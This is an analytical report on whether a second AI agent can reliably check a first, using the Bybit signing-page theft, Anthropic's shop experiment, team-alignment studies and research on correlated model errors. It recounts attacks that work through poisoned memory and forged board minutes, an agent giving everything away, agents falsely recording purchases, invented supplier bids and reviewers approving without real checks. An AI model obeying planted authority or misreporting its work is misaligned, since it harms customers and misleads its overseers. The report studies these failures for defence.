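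ServiceNow's platform has several kinds of memory with different defaults. Short-term memory carries context from one execution to the next within a conversation, normally as a summary, and sharing it is on by default. If posting and approval run in one conversation, the approving agent may therefore start with a summary of the posting agent's work. Episodic memory is also on by default. It stores past interactions and adds as many as five of them to an agent's prompt.

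Long-term memory is off by default, and ServiceNow's *Map Long-term memory category* explains that an administrator must assign each category of memory to agents individually. The administrator can therefore keep the posting agent's categories away from the approver. Oracle's *Long-Term Memory Support for Agents* describes a different arrangement, with separate notes for each user and agent, and user preferences, such as tone and level of detail, that all agents share. Those preferences would be a poor place to store a rule about payments, since one wrong entry would reach every agent the user works with.

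Experiments show that planted text can defeat a system that isolates its components. Ji and colleagues simulated a smart home in which a guest tried to get an agent to open the front door or grant access to it. One of the systems they attacked was IsolateGPT, which runs each tool in a separate compartment with its own language model, while a central model plans and assigns the work. They poisoned the database from which the system retrieves information and reported that it remained vulnerable. An invoice system with isolated posting and approving agents under a central planner has a similar layout, though the test did not include an approver.

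Mao and colleagues also included contaminated memory, which was the source of the attack in five of their 30 scenarios, or 315 of the 1,890 tasks. Their overall results combine these tasks with ones involving malicious web pages, poisoned add-ons and multi-step attacks, so the 72% figure does not measure how often attacks through contaminated memory succeed.

Ji and colleagues' defence, SEAgent, labels every agent, tool and database with security attributes and tracks how information flows between them. It then applies fixed rules to block forbidden paths or consult the user. In benchmark tests, none of the attacks succeeded, including those through poisoned databases and those in which one agent misused another. A company could use such a rule to stop a supplier's text from triggering an approval, but someone would have to label that text correctly, and the label would have to stay with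 the text if the posting agent copied it into a shared memory.

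## Separate signing keys behind one screen in the Bybit theft

An orchestrator that writes the only summary an approver reads can mislead the approver without accessing its account. Thieves misled human approvers in much the same way on 21 February 2025, when they stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai. Three people signed the transaction that gave the thieves control of the money. Each had a separate key, but all three relied on the same web page to see what they were signing.

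### Three signatures for one wallet

Bybit kept the money in a multi-signature wallet on Ethereum, a public ledger on which programs can hold and move funds. Each authorised person has a private key, a secret number needed to produce that person's signature. The wallet carries out a transaction only when enough of them have signed, so a thief with one key cannot move the funds.

The wallet's program stores the number of signatures a transfer requires. For Bybit that number was three, according to BlockSec's *#2 Bybit Incident* (2026), so no single person there could make such a transfer alone. Cyfrin's *Unpacking the $1.4 Billion Bybit Hack* puts the number of authorised signers at six. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, and two other executives signed this transfer, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a syndicated New York Times story. Zhou signed last, from home in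 Singapore.

The executives used Safe{Wallet}, a free service from the company Safe. The first signer enters a transaction on Safe's web page and signs it. Safe's server stores it, and the page shows it to the other signers for approval. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, say the server component that does this "orchestrates" the messages to sign. Once three people have signed, anyone can submit the transaction to Ethereum.

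### How the thieves altered the page

Safe and the security firm Mandiant traced the attack to a Safe developer's laptop, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). The attackers bypassed multi-factor authentication by hijacking the developer's cloud sessions. Safe and the FBI blamed a North Korean state group known as TraderTraitor or Lazarus.

Sygnia, another security firm, investigated from Bybit's side and found altered page code on every computer that had started or signed the transaction, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). The code came from Safe's cloud storage. It activated only for Bybit's wallet and one other address, which probably belonged to the attackers, so Safe's other customers saw nothing unusual. Sygnia had found no break-in at Bybit.

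Rivas and colleagues worked out from the code what happened each time a Bybit executive signed:

1. The code saved a copy of the transfer the executive meant to approve.
2. It put a different transaction in the transfer's place and sent that to the executive's signing device.
3. After the executive approved, it attached the new signature to the saved copy and sent both to Safe's server.

The next signer therefore probably saw the original transfer on the page, and the code made the same switch again.

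The substituted transaction replaced Safe's program controlling the wallet with one the thieves had written, without moving any money. The wallet accepted the change because all three signatures were valid for it. The thieves' program did not require any signatures, so they could then empty the wallet in five more transactions. The wallet lost more than 401,000 ether, Ethereum's currency. The executives thought they were moving about 13,000, according to CriptoNoticias, a Spanish-language news site.

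### Why three signatures carried one false belief

In remarks quoted by Benzinga's *Bybit Founder Says $1.4B ETH Hack May Stem From Safe Wallet Compromise*, Zhou described checking the transfer by confirming that the web address was Safe's official one and that the money was going to Bybit's own wallet. Both checks passed because the page did come from Safe and displayed the right destination. According to a summary of Zhou's account by CertiK, a blockchain security firm, all the signers saw the same false display. The second and third signers therefore repeated the first signer's check on the same evidence.

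The executives relied on the description shown on the page, but their signatures applied to the data that reached their signing devices. The description and the data normally match. On 21 February they did not, and the wallet could not detect this because it could verify only that three authorised keys had signed the change of program, not that the three people had understood it.

The thieves needed to change only one file, which all the signers' browsers then loaded, so fooling three people took little more work than fooling one. Raising the threshold to six would not have helped if all six had relied on the same web page. Hours after the theft, before anyone had found the altered file, researchers thought Lazarus had infected the executives' own devices. The Block's *How the largest crypto exchange hack happened* (2025) pointed out that the thieves would then have had to identify every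 signer, infect each one's device and deceive each person without raising suspicion, and treated this difficulty as a possible sign of inside help.

Attackers can also compromise signers' devices individually. CertiK describes a theft of about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lender, in October 2024, in which thieves compromised several developers' devices and made the Safe page on them display harmless transactions. Removing a shared dependency makes an attack harder, but a determined group may still do the extra work.

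Bybit also had an AI system that inspected suspicious withdrawals. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Oded Vanunu of the security firm Check Point argues that such systems struggled because the attackers targeted the approval process rather than the ledger. Check Point says its own monitoring flagged the attack in real time from Ethereum's records. Such a warning doesn't rely on the signing page, but a transaction has already taken effect by the time it appears in those records.

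### What the hardware devices could have shown

The executives signed with Ledgers, small devices that hold a private key and have their own screens. The altered page could change what was sent to a Ledger but did not control the Ledger's screen, so each executive had a second view of the transaction that did not depend on the page's description. Zhou admitted that he did not fully check the Ledger before signing.

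A full check would have been laborious. *How to verify Safe transactions on a hardware wallet*, an older guide by Schubotz from Safe's help centre, explained how to do one when the Ledger displays only a hash, a 64-character fingerprint of the data. It began by warning that there was "no easy UI-way of doing this". The signer had to copy the transaction's details from Safe's server, enter them into a function on a public Ethereum website, run the result through a second hashing tool and compare the answer with the hash on the Ledger's screen.

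This procedure would probably have exposed the theft, even though it took its data from Safe's own server. If Rivas and colleagues are right that the server held the original transfer, the second and third signers would have calculated a hash that didn't match the one on their Ledgers, which would have displayed the hash of the substituted transaction.

Some hardware wallets display the transaction's individual fields instead of a hash. A signer using one could have noticed an unfamiliar address, or a 1 where an ordinary transfer has a 0. The 1 meant Bybit's wallet would run another program's code as its own, which is how the thieves replaced the wallet's program. But Rivas and colleagues found that Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of this type on 14 January, so the 1 alone might not have alarmed anyone. The thieves had also named their function "transfer", which made the data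 look routine to anyone who decoded it.

Security firms disagree about how much blame the signers deserve. Cyfrin calls Zhou's incomplete check the "linchpin" of the theft and insists that signers verify every detail on the device. BlockSec treats the readability of these screens as an unsolved industry-wide problem. BlockSec's view fits the evidence better, because the information was available but using it meant doing a technical calculation by hand for a transfer that everyone considered routine. Rivas and colleagues likewise advise companies to plan for people to sign without reading.

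### Checking through a second channel

After the theft, Safe rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced its credentials. In a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), the wallet's team said that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in the wallet's programs or in the source code of its page. This is consistent with Sygnia's finding that the attackers changed the copy of the page that Safe's cloud storage delivered to browsers. An audit of the source code would therefore not have protected Bybit.

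Safe's server now checks that each signature matches the transaction submitted with it, and it rejected a mismatch when Rivas and colleagues tested it. After the first signature, this check would have blocked the method used against Bybit. But attackers who control the page could submit the harmful transaction openly, with a matching signature, and change only what the page displays to the other signers. Safe also temporarily removed its direct connection to Ledger devices, according to the news site CoinGape.

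Most outside advice was to check the transaction somewhere other than the page. *The Bybit Incident* (Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu, 2025) calls for several independent channels to validate each transaction. In Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, a signer runs a verification script on a separate, secured computer and compares the hash it produces with the hardware wallet's, byte by byte. Judging from outside, the firm thought Bybit's signers probably had only one interface for checking transactions. The script can also become a shared dependency if all the signers run the same copy on the same computer.

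In guidance updated in April 2026, Safe tells customers not to sign a transaction they can't verify. It recommends comparing the transaction on Safe's page, on the hardware wallet and in Tenderly, a service that simulates what a transaction will do. Safe describes these as isolated from one another, but its instructions tell customers to open the simulation from Safe's page. A compromised page could presumably simulate the harmless transaction and send the harmful one for signing. The guide also mentions running simulations directly on Tenderly's site and from another device, which would be safer. CertiK reports that Tenderly simulations failed to reveal the Radiant attack.

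Transactions can also be checked without relying on signers to notice a problem. The Block's *Non-custodial wallet provider Safe unveils security network* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Safe launched a trial of Safenet, a network of six organisations that check each transaction against security rules before it executes. In a later progress report, the Safe Ecosystem Foundation counted 1,398 flagged results out of 492,628 and said the checks catch the type of call used against Bybit. These figures do not measure how many flagged transactions were attacks or how many attacks passed. Such rules can catch a dangerous type of transaction, but they would probably let through an ordinary transfer to the wrong person.

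Bybit announced in *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025) that it had completed nine security audits and adopted more than 50 new measures. It added protection for its signing keys and required security experts to supervise the whole authorisation procedure. The thieves had not stolen any keys, so the supervision is more relevant to this theft than the key protection. Its value depends on whether the experts check the transaction itself or rely on the same screen as the signers.

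### The orchestrator's summary in place of the page

In the invoice example, the approving agent relies on the orchestrator's summary as Bybit's signers relied on Safe's page. Suppose the orchestrator gets the thief's account number entered into the accounting system but gives the approving agent a summary with the supplier's old number. The approver sees that this number matches the one in the supplier's file and approves the invoice, and the accounting system then pays the thief.

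An approver that read the invoice record directly from the accounting system would discover this substitution. Reading the record would not reveal the omission in the original example, because there the record and the summary agree.

The Bybit signers were better separated than most pairs of agents. They were different people with their own keys, and none of them could sign for another. They could also have phoned one another, although a call would only have confirmed that everyone saw the same transfer. Their signatures were bound to the exact content of the transaction, unlike an approval attached only to an invoice number. Even with all these protections, two agents that rely on one summary would be in the same position as the signers.

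An approving agent that receives only a summary has even less information than the executives did, because each executive's Ledger device received the real transaction, though it was hard to read.

Unlike the executives, software can check long strings of characters without getting tired, so it can compare the account number and amount in the payment record with those in the summary for every invoice. Ordinary code can do this without a language model, but the company would have to run it outside the orchestrator's control and let it block the payment when the details differ.

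## A manager agent built on the same model in Anthropic's shop experiment

Ordinary code can compare two account numbers but can't judge whether a customer deserves a refund, so a company that wants a second opinion on such decisions may ask another agent to approve them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this in a small shop at its San Francisco office, where a shopkeeper agent dealt with customers and a manager agent had to approve its financial decisions. The two agents had different names, jobs and instructions but ran on the same model, and the manager approved most of the shopkeeper's requests.

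### The shopkeeper and its manager

Anthropic ran the shop with Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. Anthropic first described the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. An agent called Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and took orders from staff on Slack. In this first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

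Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase. Anthropic moved Claudius to Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and its inventory system now always showed what the shop had paid for each item. Anthropic also added a manager agent, Seymour Cash. In one message to Claudius, the manager wrote, "All financial decisions require CEO approval," and banned prices with a margin below 50%. The two agents had their own Slack channel, where Claudius reported on targets such as selling 100 items in a week.

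Claudius was therefore the initiator and Seymour Cash the approver. Andon's founders said in an interview on *Reality*, a Latent Space technology podcast, that Claudius tended to agree whenever a customer asked for something free. They added Seymour Cash to monitor Claudius and told the manager to put profit first.

Anthropic presents the approval rule as an instruction between agents and mentions no software to enforce it. Claudius seems to have obeyed it anyway. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a deployment, probably this shop, in which two agents ran daily operations under a CEO agent. In months of operation, Andon saw no operations agent overrule or sidestep the CEO. If that was the same shop, its main problem was what the manager approved.

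### What the manager approved

After Seymour Cash became manager, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. The manager denied more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many.

Refunds and store credits are better evidence of Seymour Cash's leniency than its high approval rate, since many of the requests it approved may have been reasonable. The manager cut discounts but tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of credits. These were more expensive for the shop, because a discount gives up part of the margin on a sale, while these refunds and credits gave up all of the revenue.

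The manager agent may not have caused all of the fall in discounts. Anthropic had also improved Claudius's prompts, and staff had grown tired of pressing for deals. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite its manager.

Axel Backlund, one of Andon's founders, told Latent Space that the manager, Seymour Cash, would insist on the margin and Claudius would reply that the customer was in a difficult situation. Seymour Cash would then agree to an exception, and after more discussion the two would hold the same view. In these exchanges, the manager heard the case for an exception from the agent requesting it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a diagram in which the manager could also exchange Slack messages with staff.

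### The onion contract

A product engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash called the price lock "brilliant" and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. If the market price was above $0.65, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was below, the engineer would pay the shop.

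The Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts. Neither agent objected to the plan until another employee told them about the law. Seymour Cash then cancelled it.

The manager's message included research on two suppliers as well as the proposed terms. Seymour Cash had therefore helped to draft the deal it was meant to approve, which left no agent to check the deal. The same problem arises when a clerk and a controller prepare a payment together, even if they think very differently.

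### Whether the common model was the cause

Anthropic wrote that Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's "deficiencies and blind spots", which made sense because they were the same underlying model. It also suspected that training the models to be helpful had led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Lukas Petersson, Andon's other founder, similarly told Latent Space that he thinks the agents remain helpful assistants however hard developers prompt them to pursue profit, and return to that behaviour when hours of their own conversation fill their context. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages until morning, eventually about "eternal transcendence".

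This explanation is plausible, but the experiment never tested a manager built on a different model. Other developers also train their models to be helpful, so such a manager might have been just as generous.

Seymour Cash had stricter instructions than Claudius, so giving the approver a different role was not enough. But Anthropic credits more forceful prompts with fixing some of the manager's faults, including the all-night conversations, and better prompts also reduced Claudius's unwise discounts. This suggests that some of the trouble came from the wording of the instructions rather than the model.

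The shared channel let Claudius argue repeatedly for the same exception. An approver that received each request once and answered yes or no would be harder to persuade this way. The manager also had a sales target of $15,000 in revenue for the quarter, which gave it a reason to approve deals. The target might help explain the manager's enthusiasm for the onion contract, but not the refunds.

Anthropic had more success with a third agent, Clothius, which designed and ordered merchandise such as T-shirts and stress balls. Anthropic partly credited the clear separation of roles, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Clothius took over part of the work, whereas Seymour Cash had to judge Claudius's decisions. Two agents with the same blind spots can divide work well as long as neither has to catch the other's mistakes. Even so, the shop sold its own branded hats at a loss of about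 50% each, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic was not entirely sure why.

One of the most effective changes was a fixed procedure. Anthropic prompted Claudius to research the price and delivery time of a new product before making an offer. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the offers became more realistic.

### Forged board minutes at the Wall Street Journal

In late 2025, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try to trick the agents. Joanna Stern's article about the three-week test, republished by the Greek news outlet To Vima, describes a version without a manager and then one with Seymour Cash as manager.

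The first version ran on Sonnet 3.7. When a journalist invented a company rule and demanded that Claudius stop charging, Claudius cut every price to zero. After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added the manager. Claudius then rejected price cuts and special orders for a while. The manager may have helped, but so may the better model.

Then a reporter, Katherine Long, showed Claudius a PDF that described the business as existing partly to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the newsroom. She also supplied forged minutes of a board meeting in which the board had suspended Seymour Cash's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour Cash. After the two discussed it, the manager accepted the board's decision, and everything became free again.

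Long attacked the manager's authority instead of asking it to approve a bad purchase. The manager learned of the supposed board decision from the agent it supervised, and its authority depended on what the two agents believed. In the invoice example, forged minutes might persuade the approving agent to consent, but they could not change the accounting system's permissions.

Anthropic and Andon suggested that Claudius's context had filled up, which makes it easier for a model to lose track of its goals. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing team, said this model also had fewer guardrails than publicly available models. Neither explanation requires the manager and the shopkeeper to share a model. A different model could also have accepted the minutes if it couldn't ask a real owner about them.

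Anthropic staff had already shown how easily people could confuse Claudius about who was in charge. Claudius ran a vote to choose the manager's name, then announced that an employee called Mihir had won the manager's job. The project's overseers had to take back control and give it to Seymour Cash.

### Why agents in teams check less

A group of agents may also check less than one agent would, because each leaves the checking to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. It could happen with the invoice agents if the posting agent left the bank details for the approver to check and the approver assumed the posting agent had already checked them.

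Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested for this by comparing a team of agents with a single agent on the same model, so any difference had to come from the way the team worked. The team had eight coders and a project manager that divided the job into eight parts. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both with the test data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

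A more capable model did not reliably make the team safer. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

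Another model read the transcripts for signs of diffusion of responsibility. In the sepsis task, teams running Mythos Preview tested the finished program less often than the single agent did. They also noticed harmful results less often and were less likely to try to fix those they noticed. Accounting for these behaviours reduced the single agent's average advantage across all five models by 84%, from 24 points to 4. In the news task, the reduction was only 16% and was not statistically significant. The researchers caution that they observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so the 84% reduction does not establish that the behaviours caused the single agent's advantage.

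In some of the teams, a coder could not finish a part until a reviewer had approved it. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and a manager who reviewed everything. They tested each arrangement with and without instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system, and none reliably closed the gap.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), describes how such reviews can fail. In one run, a coder asked for approval of a method that maximised misinformation. The reviewing agent had itself written a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the method without mentioning the conflict. In general, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve, which gave the "appearance of oversight without its substance". However,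 the gap in alignment between teams and single agents almost disappeared with Opus 4.5 in two of three settings, and the study found no general gap for OpenAI's GPT models.

### Team arrangements that helped

Srinivasan and colleagues had more success when they made one coder the safety lead. This agent was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file, whoever had written it. In some teams the project manager also wrote a safety document for all the coders before dividing up the work. These are the estimated gains in the sepsis task across the five models:

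| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team in share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points |
| Single agent | 24.1 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 points |

The lead and the document together were also the most reliable combination in the news task, though with Opus 4.6 the team still scored 8 points below the single agent. The document barely changed how often agents tested the program or found harm. The researchers think it made the coders more cautious when working on their own parts.

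The safety lead ran on the same model as the coders whose work it corrected, so a checker can be useful without running on a different model. It was responsible for the whole result and could test and change it. The study also included consulting tasks, in which an ethics lead was outside the normal chain of delegation and had authority over the team. A language model judge gave proposals from these teams higher ethics scores than a single agent's when the agents ran on Opus 4.1.

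However, all the agents in these experiments were trying to cooperate, and nobody tried to deceive the lead. A safety lead might prevent neglect but still believe the same forged minutes as everyone else.

### Later runs with newer models

Backlund told Latent Space that the two agents divided their work quite well on a Sonnet model newer than those used in the second phase. Seymour Cash ran new projects, such as selling a mystery box, while Claudius handled daily requests and was better at not setting prices too low. The manager now did more of the shop's work itself, and Backlund saw less need for it to restrain Claudius.

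The manager's orders still did not always take effect. In one case, Seymour Cash told Claudius not to buy an item, but Claudius had already started the checkout and completed it before reading the message. The order could have stopped the purchase only if completing the checkout had required the manager's approval.

Another Andon agent, Vendo, did better with a forged document. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that about 25 Fortune journalists tested it before a conference in June 2026. One editor faked a letter on hotel letterhead to make a request look official, and Vendo rejected it. The Wall Street Journal ran a different test, so this result does not show that Seymour Cash would now reject the forged minutes. Vendo also lost track of several orders and recorded that it had obtained items when it had not, so an approver relying on its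 notes would have been misled.

Newer models may also pursue profit too aggressively, whereas Claudius was too generous. Claude Opus 5 set a record in Andon's simulated vending business while inventing supplier bids and ignoring refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). If a shopkeeper on that model withheld refunds owed to customers, a manager on the same model might approve that as readily as Seymour Cash approved exceptions.

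## Whether a differently built checker fails independently

Anthropic's shop never had a manager built on a different model from the shopkeeper's. A company could run the agent that posts its invoices on one developer's model and the agent that approves them on another's. The change helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Software engineers faced the same question in the 1980s, when some proposed making critical programs safer by having several teams each write a version of the same program.

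### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. A computer then runs every version on each input and takes the majority answer. Proponents assumed that separately written versions would rarely fail on the same input.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students all worked from one specification, which Knight and Leveson had corrected based on an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then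 ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post about the experiment.

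Knight and Leveson measured the excess as

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

where K is the number of inputs on which two or more programs failed, n is the number of tests, and P is the probability of such a joint failure if the programs fail independently. A z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. The result was 100.51.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification. The common faults they had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a shared education at one university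 did not explain the overlap either.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that its student programmers had worked too casually, that the testing was inadequate, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to a later UCLA experiment with six programs, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

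Knight and Leveson answered each of these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They mainly argued that the UCLA team had never tested independence, because it had counted identical faults in the code rather than how often the programs failed together. Two programs can fail on the same input because of faults that look unrelated. Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's, which found that failures were not independent.

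The reply is one side's account, but the NASA result is hard to dismiss because one of the critics, John Kelly, took part in that study. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, also called the independence assumption problematic in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* and argued that no experiment could justify it for systems that must almost never fail.

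Knight and Leveson's result applied to one program and might not extend to others. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that it fails or that nobody should use it. A company also assumes independence when it multiplies the posting agent's error rate by the approving agent's.

### The same program written by coding agents

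In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, using 23 models in all. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and the researchers then ran those on the million inputs.

More than half of these programs never failed. The others failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many made the same mistake in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The paper's abstract attributes many of the common failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Its fault analysis fits "hard" better than "ambiguous",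 because this mistake is geometric and only a smaller group of failures came from unclear wording.

Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. Voting could not help when two of the three programs made the same mistake, and the worst groups failed on 419 inputs.

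An approving agent can likewise catch a mistake that only the posting agent makes, but the payment goes through if both agents misread the invoice in the same way.

### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' published answers to multiple-choice questions. On the Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing.

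Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. Sharing an architecture added about 8 points on HuggingFace. Pairs of more accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers corrected for this:

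similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A score of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracies would. More capable models had higher scores, even though Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models from other developers. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

Similar overlaps appear in other kinds of work:

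- Law: in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.
- Judging: in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models on a panel were wrong on 5.1% of items, where independence predicts less than one item in the whole test. The nine gave about as much information as two independent judges.
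- Forecasting: in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

Findings on family and capability are mixed. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. They found that the stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures, and they suggest that stronger models avoid the simple errors that weaker ones share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found that errors were not clearly more alike within a family than across families.

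Choosing a different model did help in both studies. In the estimation study, the errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.91 when both came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much reliability improved when three programs voted by majority. The gain was 27% of what independent failures would have allowed when one model wrote all three programs, and 44% when at least two models contributed. A second model is still far from independent, and the developer's name is a poor guide to how much it will help.

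### When both models accept a false claim

Agreement on wrong answers does not directly measure how well one model checks another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, came closer by having two models judge the same claims and counting how often both accepted a false one. They tested 15 models from five families, and their formula for the rate of joint acceptance is

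joint rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the share that both models accept if their errors are independent, and the second is the amount that correlation adds. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, both accept 0.5% when their errors are independent. If the first model also accepts every false claim that the second accepts, the shared rate is 5%, ten times higher, with no change in either model's accuracy.

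Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the models' judgements were read another way, joint acceptance was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Correlation produced only about half of the joint errors, and the rest came from each model's own error rate. The best single step may therefore be to choose a more accurate checker, even one from the same family.

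These percentages come from probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, rather than from the models' written answers. Written answers did worse: joint acceptance was 13.3% when both methods were made equally likely to call a claim true. However, judging a short claim from memory differs from checking an invoice against a supplier's file.

### Whether models are lenient towards similar models

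A model that checks another's answer may accept it because it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the marking key for the others. The marking model gave less accurate models higher scores than they deserved, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had chosen that answer too. The inflation was especially large for models from its own company or family. An approving agent can be lenient in this way without favouritism and without knowing which model posted the invoice.

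Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Across all nine judges, models that made similar mistakes to the judge got higher marks, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. The effect extended to models outside the judge's own family, so a company cannot rule it out by buying the approver's model from another developer.

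The study measured correlations and did not establish cause. *Verification Mirage* (2026) adds that a permissive checker may accept many wrong answers whoever wrote them. To tell whether a checker favours its own answers or is lenient in general, a tester has to compare how often it accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts other models' wrong answers. For the invoice agents, either kind of leniency lets a bad payment through, but changing the model would fix only the checker's leniency towards its own answers.

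### The prompt template as a common specification

The students in Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment all worked from one specification. Two agents whose instructions come from one prompt template also share a specification, even if they run on different models. The students' specification was sound, yet their programs still failed on some of the same inputs. A faulty specification is worse, because every program that follows it correctly will be wrong on the same inputs.

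If the template tells both agents to trust the bank details on the latest invoice, for example, the approver will accept the thief's account number because it is following its instructions correctly. A more capable model would not prevent this, since it would follow the same bad rule more reliably.

Giving the approver a different style of prompt may not do much to make it fail independently. Nogueira and colleagues tried a plain request, a request to reason step by step and a request for an unconventional solution, all with the same description of the problem. Programs written under different styles failed together almost exactly as often as programs written under the same style, while changing the model made a clear difference.

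That experiment tested writing code rather than reviewing it, and none of the three styles mentioned a specific danger. Telling the approver to look for changed bank details alters what it checks, so that could help more than telling it to think carefully. In Anthropic's shop, more forceful prompts corrected some of the manager's faults.

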